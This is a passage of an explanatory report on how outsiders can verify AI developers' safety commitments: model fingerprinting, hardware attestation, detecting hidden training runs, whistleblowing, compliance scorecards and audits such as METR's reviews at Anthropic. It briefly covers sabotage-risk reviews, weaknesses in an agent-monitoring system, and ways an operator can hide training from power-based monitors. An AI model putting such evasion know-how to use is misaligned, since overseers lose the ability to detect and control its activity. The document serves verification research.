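Network layouts, alarm settings, staff names and unfixed flaws should stay private, but the reviewer needs to see most of them, under strict controls. If the company delays publishing a result until it has fixed a flaw, it should set a maximum delay in advance. Otherwise, an embarrassing result could stay secret indefinitely.

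Some companies already publish details of this kind. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a control that lets only approved programs run, which is one of RAND's SL4 measures. The report also describes limits on how much data can leave Anthropic's systems. Anthropic enforces these limits in its network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. These details show roughly how far Anthropic has got towards SL4 but give a thief little help in getting past the limits.

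The same commentary judges the security of frontier developers to be broadly equivalent to SL3, though this is an outsider's estimate that is not based on an attack test. It also recounts a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Because reaching a model is different from copying its weights, a company could keep a promise about weights and still fail to control who uses the model. It therefore needs separate promises, and separate logs, for the two.

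### Showing that the tested model is the deployed model

A safety test is worth little to the public if the company tests one version of a model and releases another. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is the simplest protection against this:

1. The tester runs the file of model weights through a public formula that produces a short string of characters. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string.
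2. The tester puts the string in the test report.
3. At release, the company runs the same formula on the file it is about to deploy.
4. A reviewer compares the two strings.

Matching fingerprints prove that the two files are identical, but not that the tests were good or that the company went on to serve customers from that file. They also leave out everything around the weights. The weights of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 would have the same fingerprint if the two models differ only in outside filters. A useful fingerprint therefore has to cover the filters, standing instructions and tools as well. Harmless changes also alter the fingerprint, so a company that compresses a model to run it more cheaply has to explain the mismatch.

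Fingerprinting software is free and standard, and a company could start using it immediately. It could also fingerprint internal documents. If it published a test report's fingerprint on the day it signed the report, a reviewer who saw the report a year later could confirm that nobody had changed it.

To show what a company's servers are actually running, the reviewer needs *attestation*, a signed statement from the hardware about the software loaded on it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works roughly as follows:

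1. A processor sets aside a sealed area whose memory it encrypts, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside.
2. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software in that area and signs it with a secret key that nobody can extract. Outsiders check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.
3. The company loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted tests. Neither sees the other's material.
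4. The tests run, and the hardware signs a record linking the fingerprints of the model and the tests to the score. The record goes into a public log.
5. When a customer later uses the model, a sealed area checks that its fingerprint matches the one in the log, and refuses to run it if not.

Unlike a plain fingerprint, this stops the company from attesting to one model and answering the customer with another. It also keeps the test questions secret from the company, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

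The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors, producing 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The uncompressed model, running on a graphics chip without the sealed area, produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. Schnabl and colleagues expected suitable graphics chips to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, but in 2025 they noted that the technology did not yet support models spread over several such chips, as the largest models are.

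Attestation also moves trust from the developer to the hardware maker. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of the evidence depends on how well the maker built the sealed area and whether the list of approved fingerprints is current. Thiergart and colleagues found in March 2026 that commercial AI chips still fell short of what SL5 needs. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and makers' security claims don't cover attackers who can physically tamper with the chip. This gap matters a great deal if the developer is the party under suspicion, because the chips are in the developer's own building. For now, attestation is practical for small models and for developers whom nobody suspects of attacking their own hardware.

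### Finding undeclared training runs

Under the Seoul commitments, a company may have to stop developing a model altogether. To check that it has stopped, an outsider needs to know how the company is using its chips.

The simplest method is accounting. A company with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If its declared jobs account for 240,000, a reviewer can ask about the other 60,000. Chips sit idle and break down, so the gap proves nothing by itself. The company should have records that explain the gap, but it writes those records itself, which is the method's weakness.

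Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check them, named after a DeepMind language model:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip takes a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory and stores it where the chip's owner can't change it.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
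3. An inspector chooses chips at random, reads the stored fingerprints and looks for physical tampering.
4. The owner produces the transcript that accounts for each fingerprint, and the inspector tests whether it is genuine.
5. Authorities track sales of chips so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

The inspector needs to find only one incriminating chip, so the sampling arithmetic applies again. Take a training run that needs about 115,000 days of work by a single Nvidia H100 chip, at a company that owns 100,000 of them. To finish in 30 days the run uses about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the stock. If each chip stores a fingerprint every ten days on average, the chance that it stores at least one during the run is 1 − e^(−3), about 95%. A randomly chosen chip therefore holds evidence with probability 0.038 × 0.95, or about 0.036. The number of chips to inspect for a 90% chance of finding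 at least one is:

log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − 0.036) ≈ 63

That means inspecting about 63 chips a month, or some 770 a year. A run 13 times larger would take only about 60 inspections a year. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would take more than 24,000, because it would occupy so few of the chips. Shavit's guarantee also applies only to runs at least twice the permitted size, since a fingerprint taken before a run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation.

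A matching transcript would show what a company trained on the monitored chips. It would not reveal small training runs, work on older chips without the necessary features, or later copying of the finished weights. The system also needs a reliable way to detect forged transcripts, which Shavit left for other researchers to develop. The system is designed for governments that distrust each other, and no developer could adopt all of it alone.

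Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues surveyed the options in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They considered security features inside chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They concluded that, without substantial research progress, a determined cheat could probably get round all three, and suggested trying them out through voluntary commitments by companies.

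Power measurement has since advanced the most in published tests. About once a second during large training runs, thousands of chips pause their calculations to exchange results, so power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a data centre's supply could detect that rhythm. In simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight ways to hide a run, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method. The strongest version escaped up to 73% of five-minute checks, but measurements over a full day detected at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, hiding a run this way required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

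These numbers are encouraging, but they come from a model of a data centre. Nobody had yet tried the method on measurements from a real one, and it also flags other work with a similar rhythm.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used real hardware, but only one chip. The verifier first records the electric current while the chip does its declared work, then watches for anything different. The system detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. A rate based on one alarm is uncertain, but if it held, a site with a sensor on each of 10,000 chips would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

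The recordings of declared work were the weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised the alarm almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. A dishonest operator could do more harm by training a model while the verifier is making the recordings. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm level made the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. A verifier using such a monitor therefore has to control the recordings as closely as the sensor.

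### Reports by employees

For a promise of restraint, the best evidence available today may come from the people who would have to help break it. A secret training run needs engineers, and one of them may object. Baker and colleagues rated whistleblower programmes as simpler and closer to ready than the technical methods, but found their effect unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

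In a made-up example, each person who knows about a breach has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance of at least one report is 92%. If only five know, it is 23%. Strong security can therefore make this evidence weaker. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights. That limit protects against theft but also reduces the number of potential witnesses.

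In practice, employees don't decide independently whether to speak up. Homewood and colleagues list reasons why staff keep quiet, including fear of retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, and confidentiality agreements. Pay can be another reason, because a whole team may own shares that would rise in value with a successful release. Legal protection helps with retaliation but doesn't remove this financial incentive.

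An employee's report also needs checking, because the employee may have seen only part of a project and misunderstood it, or may have a grudge. The most useful reports point to something a reviewer can check, such as a date, a project name or a block of chips missing from the accounts. Reports have to go to someone who can demand the relevant records and who doesn't answer to the managers involved.

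A lack of reports is much harder to interpret. A company that says it received no reports this year may have done nothing wrong, or its staff may not trust the reporting channel. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews, which reach people who would never come forward on their own. A reviewer could ask everyone who works on training whether they know of any run missing from the company's list. People could still lie, but they would have to lie in answer to a direct question, and the reviewer could compare their answers.

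## What public records show about compliance

Companies hold most of the evidence about their own conduct, so researchers checking compliance with the voluntary lists have mostly relied on what companies choose to publish. Some of the resulting scores are based on what a company has shown that it did, and others on what its safety framework says it will do. A company can score well on the second kind without following its framework.

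### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of company conduct. It scores the 16 companies that signed the first White House list, 15 in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. It splits the list's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and sets a criterion for each. The commitment on public reporting became seven indicators, and the one on flaws found by outsiders became two.

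The researchers accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, such as system cards, technical reports, blog posts and policies. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analyses. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all, and gave a source and a quotation for each. When the two disagreed, the whole team decided the score. A company's total is the share of the 30 indicators it met.

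One promise was to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". A company earned the point for this promise only if it had published something showing that it restricts access to the weights in particular, not just to data or code. OpenAI got the point because it had described an internal service, AccessManager, that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic got zero because its policy discussed tools for managing access but did not tie them specifically to the weights. It did earn a related point for protecting its weights, partly because it was introducing two-person controls.

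OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The scores varied at least as much between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies whose models make neither got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do; five reported tests for severe dangers |
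| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering every listed risk |
| Social benefit | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens to understand AI |
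| Flaws found by outsiders | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Companies scored highest on the commitment about AI-generated audio and images, partly because eight of the 16 had no model that produces either and got the four points automatically. But the other eight still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Some of that gap comes from the rubric, which gave two information-sharing points for forum membership alone. But two points out of 30 are worth about 7 percentage points, so they explain only a small part of the gap.

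### What a zero means

A zero means that the scorers found no public document good enough to earn the point. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could protect its weights well, say nothing about it publicly and score zero. The eleven companies that scored zero on weight security therefore may or may not have protected their weights.

Wang and colleagues accept that companies have reasonable grounds for withholding some of this information, since security details can help a thief and a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. But they note that at least one company had met each of the three weight-security indicators on the basis of public documents, so the others could probably disclose more without revealing much sensitive information.

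A point can also mean less than it seems to. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety practices because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to credit any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it.

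Several companies have published accounts of how they met the commitments, and the scorers rejected some of their claims. Meta counted its public reports on its models as information sharing. The scorers counted those reports under public reporting and required information sharing to include more than what is public. The White House text never defined what would satisfy the information-sharing promise, so neither Meta nor the scorers can show that the other is wrong. The scorers also rejected Salesforce's claim about its bug bounty, because the company had not stated that the bounty covers its AI systems.

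An earlier inquiry reached similar results from different evidence. In 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less progress on information sharing and reports by outsiders.

This evidence does not show that the commitments changed what companies do. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices fitted the commitments better.

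They make three recommendations for future lists:

- **Precise wording.** A commitment should state its goal and the evidence that would show that a company has met it.
- **Suitable targets.** Some signatories promised to guard model weights although they largely don't develop models. A later White House list, on sexual images made without consent, gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to match their different products.
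- **Public verification.** Companies should report on each commitment, for example six months after signing.

The last would take the least effort to adopt. Anthropic already keeps a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues praise the page as a model for the industry but do not endorse its contents.

### Self-reporting under the Hiroshima code

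The G7's code already has a regular reporting process. In February 2025 the OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which it asks companies and other bodies structured questions about the code's eleven actions. It publishes the answers in full under each respondent's name.

Participation stalled after the first round. The first 19 responses appeared in April 2025, according to the *Reporting Framework* of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the round ended with 25. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the civil society group CAIDP, still showed a total of 25 on 4 May 2026.

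The OECD launched a simpler version later that month, with separate questions for organisations that build models, build applications or only use them. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had promised to report under it. They include Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Wider membership is good for the scheme, but it doesn't add much to what the public knows about frontier AI.

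Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) relayed the main finding of the OECD's analysis of the first round of reports, that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure", with methods such as adversarial testing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that had reported. The analysis relied on participants' voluntary self-reports, and the OECD warns that taking part does not amount to complying with any other framework. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* noted that participation is not an endorsement or certification either.

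Even so, the scheme gives readers several companies' answers to the same questions, which the White House list never did. Anyone can see when a company leaves a question on incident reporting nearly blank. But a scorer working from scattered blog posts can't tell whether a company had nothing to report or just never wrote about the subject.

### Grading what the policies say

In October 2023, six companies published their policies alongside a British list of 42 practices. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 15 researchers writing for a Cambridge University centre, quickly compared the two, giving each company 0, 1 or 2 points for each practice. Anthropic scored 82% of the maximum, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

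Some of those marks depended on small details. Anthropic lost points on training data mainly because it seemed to think the government was asking about users' data. Most of the companies lost points on responsible capability scaling because they had not yet published a policy, and several published one in the following months. All six met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the scorers sensibly took as a sign that the wording was too vague.

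Stelling and colleagues used a much harder test to rate the twelve safety frameworks for SaferAI. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

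These figures are low partly by design, since the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. The more useful number may be 54%, three times the median, which a company would score if it copied the best clause for each criterion from companies' published frameworks.

The scores cover only the frameworks' text. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a system card. A framework can also earn credit for having thresholds even if they are too high to catch anything. These figures come from an edition that assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not its February 2026 rewrite, and SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

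The AI Safety Index mixes the two kinds of score. For its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded nine companies from A+ to F. Only one of the six areas covers the safety frameworks. The others include the tests companies actually ran, harms their products have caused, and whistleblower protection. Each company's overall grade is the average across the areas. Anthropic scored highest, with a C+ (2.66 on a scale up to 4.3). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with Mistral last at 0.33.

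Some of the indicators used to grade companies have little to do with keeping promises. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company that has kept all its commitments gets no credit on this indicator unless it has endorsed the call. Other indicators give credit for signing the Seoul commitments or reporting to the OECD, so a company can improve its grade by joining a voluntary list as well as by following one.

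Six companies appear in at least three of these assessments:

| Company | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues: policy against the UK menu, 2023 | Wang and colleagues: public record to the end of 2024 | Stelling and colleagues: text of the framework, 2025 | Future of Life Institute: frameworks, then overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 80% | 34% | B-, C+ |
| OpenAI | 74% | 83% | 33% | C+, C |
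| Google or Google DeepMind | 75% | 77% | 20% | C, C |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 48% | 67% | 21% | C-, D+ |
| Amazon | 58% | 67% | 18% | Not graded |

The percentages are not comparable across columns, so an "OpenAI safety score" could be either 83% or 33% unless the test is named. The 83% means OpenAI published acceptable evidence for 25 specific points, many of them easy, while the 33% means its framework falls far short of what a nuclear regulator might expect.

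### How much depends on the scorer

The order at the top is fragile. In SaferAI's ratings, Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of its strong score on governance (49% against 35%). OpenAI is ahead on identifying and analysing risks. If those two groups counted for 30% each instead of 25%, and the other two for 20% each, the result would be:

Anthropic: 0.3 × (26 + 21) + 0.2 × (41 + 49) = 32.1

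OpenAI: 0.3 × (32 + 28) + 0.2 × (38 + 35) = 32.6

OpenAI would then come first, even though neither framework had changed. The White House scores also depend on the weighting. Wang and colleagues count all 30 indicators equally, which gives the commitment on public reporting more than three times the weight of the one on flaws found by outsiders. If each of the eight commitments counts equally instead, the average score drops from 53% to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google.

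Scores also depend on small decisions about which companies an indicator should apply to. As far as Wang and colleagues know, Palantir does not develop frontier models. The 17% average for weight security includes Palantir as a zero. Their detailed results give it full marks by default, which raises the average to 23%, cuts the number of zeros to ten, and raises Palantir's own total from 37% to 47%. Half of its 14 points are then for promises about things it doesn't make. Leaving out indicators that don't apply would be fairer, and would give Palantir 7 out of 23, or 30%.

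Scorers also read the same document differently. The two who scored companies on the White House commitments agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (75.6%) and disagreed on 117, or about seven per company. Two people who each gave points at random to about half the items would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly midway between chance and full agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic finished one indicator apart, and would have tied if the team had read Anthropic's access tools as covering its weights.

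The scorers were not this strict with every company. They denied Amazon the point for red-teaming every listed risk because they found no evidence that it tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. They gave Anthropic that point, but their published reason mentions neither risk. Anthropic's documents may well cover both, but the published reason doesn't show whether they do.

Readers can find such problems because Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score, as did Stelling and colleagues for their 780. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and some of its experts' comments, but it keeps their individual grades confidential and lets each expert decide how much each indicator matters. Readers therefore can't see how far the experts disagreed or work out how a different weighting would change the results. Those details might explain why Z.ai and Alibaba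 Cloud, which haven't published frameworks, each got a D- for frameworks, only slightly below the D for xAI, which has published one. The Institute attributes the two companies' grades partly to their safety teams and to their having signed relevant commitments.

Agreement between the ratings, such as both putting Anthropic first, is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because the Institute's section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence.

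All of these methods give credit for disclosure. The Institute surveyed the nine companies to fill gaps in the public record, and only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Answering the survey is one of the indicators. The Institute admits that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it can't assess how much they invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. A company that honestly reports a weak test can therefore outscore one that runs a good test in private. This is reasonable if the aim is to get companies to publish more, but it makes the scores a poor guide to which company is safest.

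Changes in how much companies disclose make compliance scores harder to compare over time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before. If a company's score falls in such a year, the company may be doing less for safety or only publishing less about it.

A company that knows the rubric can also write to score well on it. Stelling and colleagues mark down phrases like "may consider", so a company could quickly raise its score by changing them to "will". It could reach 54% by copying its competitors' best clauses, without hiring any engineers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make promises mainly for the sake of their reputation.

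I don't think this is a strong reason to stop scoring frameworks. A company that says it "will" do something can face legal liability, and outsiders can catch it if it doesn't. But these risks only matter if somebody checks what the company did. A higher rating after a rewrite shows that the promise has improved, and the next thing to look for is a test report, a log or a delayed release that the new wording required.

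## Reviews and audits by outsiders

An outsider usually needs the company's permission to look for that test report or log. Several developers gave permission in 2025 and 2026, and the six signatories of the White House accord have now promised to hire outside auditors. What the public learns from such a review depends first on which of two questions the reviewer tries to answer.

A *compliance review* checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. An *adequacy review* checks whether following the framework is enough to limit the risk. Under Google DeepMind's flexible clause on weight security, for example, a compliance reviewer would pass the company if records showed that it had judged a lower level of protection adequate. An adequacy reviewer would check whether that level could prevent someone from stealing the weights.

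The two reviews also require different people. A bank auditor could check whether a committee met or whether every release has a signed test report, but only someone who knows how dangerous models behave could judge whether the tests would detect one.

### Six choices in a compliance review

In their guide to compliance reviews, Homewood and colleagues ask six practical questions and suggest three sets of answers, from the cheapest to the most thorough. The "Big Four" in the table are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

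| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with experts from several fields |
| From what information? | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Those, plus internal procedures and staff interviews | All of those, plus daily operations, system logs and the models |
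| How does the reviewer judge compliance? | Grades the framework's own wording | Tests a short list of specific controls | Tests a detailed list of controls |
| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | The overall result to the public; a summary to selected outsiders | A summary to the public; details to selected outsiders |
| What follows from a failure? | No delay to anything | Some work waits until the company complies in a few key areas | Some work waits until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
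| When? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The main difficulty in choosing a reviewer is a gap in skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms highly on everything except knowledge of AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never done a compliance review when the guide appeared in 2025. Pairing the two covers both gaps, though it can make it unclear who is responsible for a wrong result. Law firms have a particular advantage, because legal privilege can protect their findings. That might persuade a company worried about lawsuits to agree to a review, but it could also keep the findings from everyone else.

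Vague promises make the third question hard to answer. If a framework requires staff to consult experts "as appropriate", a reviewer can either turn that into something testable or report that nobody can tell whether the company complied. Such a report is still useful because it gives the company a list of clauses to rewrite. Homewood and colleagues also describe a five-level scale for grading how well a process works. A company that promises to forecast when its models will reach a capability threshold, but rarely does so, is at level one. At level three, usually the target, it forecasts consistently and managers use the forecasts in their decisions. The three packages omit this scale because it goes beyond checking compliance.

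The least a company could disclose is that a review took place. Nuclear power offers a precedent, since an operator may announce that its industry association has reviewed a plant while the results stay confidential. If AI companies did the same, the public would learn almost nothing, because a company could announce a review it had failed.

Even the comprehensive package doesn't require everything to wait until the company complies in full. The company defines the key areas before the review, which is sensible, but Homewood and colleagues also allow it to act on only the findings it agrees with. Reviewers make mistakes, so a company needs some way to object. But if its objection is final, it can dismiss any damaging finding. Publishing disputed findings next to the company's reply would be fairer.

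An annual review is slow for this industry. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a reviewer who came once a year could be examining a model that was no longer the newest. Homewood and colleagues consider reviews triggered by a release or an incident. Staff tend to behave better when they expect a reviewer, which would be an advantage before a release. But a review could delay the release, and companies would resist that.

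An outside review benefits a company because employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers, and the board learns whether its policy works in practice. Rivals benefit too. Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if competitors have weak ones, and good evidence that a competitor is keeping its safeguards removes that justification. A review requires fees and a lot of senior staff time, and a small company would need some of this even for a narrow review. The most serious drawback may be the risk of a mistaken pass, because people who trust the result will stop looking for problems.

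Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the first two packages for a first review. They also point out that the choices depend on each other; for example, a developer would gain little by paying an AI evaluation firm to read organisation charts.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much trust an audit deserves, which can differ greatly even between two audits that end in a pass. The auditor would assess both compliance and adequacy by verifying a company's claims and comparing its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

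- **AAL-1** is the best of what outsiders do today. The auditor depends heavily on information that the company provides and can mostly speak only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. The auditor looks at risks across the whole company. This is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
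- **AAL-3** takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

At the higher levels, an auditor may need access to the models' internals, training records, details of how computing power is allocated, governance records, and staff for interviews. Access should increase with the level and scope of the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

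Many people probably think an "audit" gives a higher level of assurance on this scale than anyone can yet provide. At the levels available now, an auditor can miss a determined deception. A contract that promises only an "independent audit" therefore omits the most important detail, the level of assurance, which would be easy to add.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit finding to expire when any condition it depends on changes, for example when the company replaces the model. The auditor would list these conditions. Under the accord, by contrast, a company could cite an old report indefinitely.

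The proposal has many informed supporters, and its authors come from universities, think tanks and AI evaluators. Several authors work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. This makes the lack of evidence about how well such audits work in AI more important, though it is no reason to dismiss the argument.

### What METR found at Anthropic

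METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that two Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, again with an unredacted copy, and found that Anthropic had mostly represented its evidence clearly.

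The next review was much more critical. In May METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the size of its sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

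METR's reviews were closer to adequacy reviews than compliance reviews, because METR was testing an argument about risk. By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both promised to commission compliance reviews of their frameworks, according to Homewood and colleagues. To show that it has kept that promise, either company would need to publish at least the reviewer's name, the dates of the review and the version of the framework reviewed.

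METR has also worked with other developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In October 2026, METR reported several previously unknown weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents.

The most detailed case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying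 that the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. As Bot Mutiny reports, the estimate is uncertain:

| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
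| Anthropic's index of benchmark results | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last row could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and called that figure substantially uncertain too.

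These numbers don't settle whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The threshold requires a doubling, and the plausible range extends from well below that to well above it. METR also measured from a fixed period, whereas Anthropic's policy uses a baseline without significant help from AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thought, after reading the report and the policy together, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz). Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met.

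#### What readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Its findings did depend on that material. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but, to avoid helping other developers move faster, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

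The table makes the redactions much less harmful than silent ones, because readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they still can't check the reasoning. METR reported that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion, so readers lose more by relying on METR's judgment than they would if the evidence had been clear.

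One way around this is to give the full report to someone who isn't a competitor. Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted audits to the board, and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a summary. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full METR report and endorses another writer's call to subpoena Anthropic.

#### The August risk report

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which shows more clearly what an outsider with inside access can add. METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

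*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with a private version; METR had read both. Publicly, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, but not yet a doubling. Privately, its central estimate was a factor of just under two, and it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

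Anthropic has a partial defence, since its central estimate was below two and it thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But the company's policy attaches consequences to a doubling, so a reader of the public report would have concluded that the company was clearly below that threshold, when Anthropic privately thought it might have crossed it. Revealing this required someone who could compare the two versions and was free to describe the difference, because scoring public documents could not have shown it.

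### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

The accord doesn't define who qualifies to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objected in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could both comply with it through reviews of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but anyone can confirm the criticism by reading the accord.

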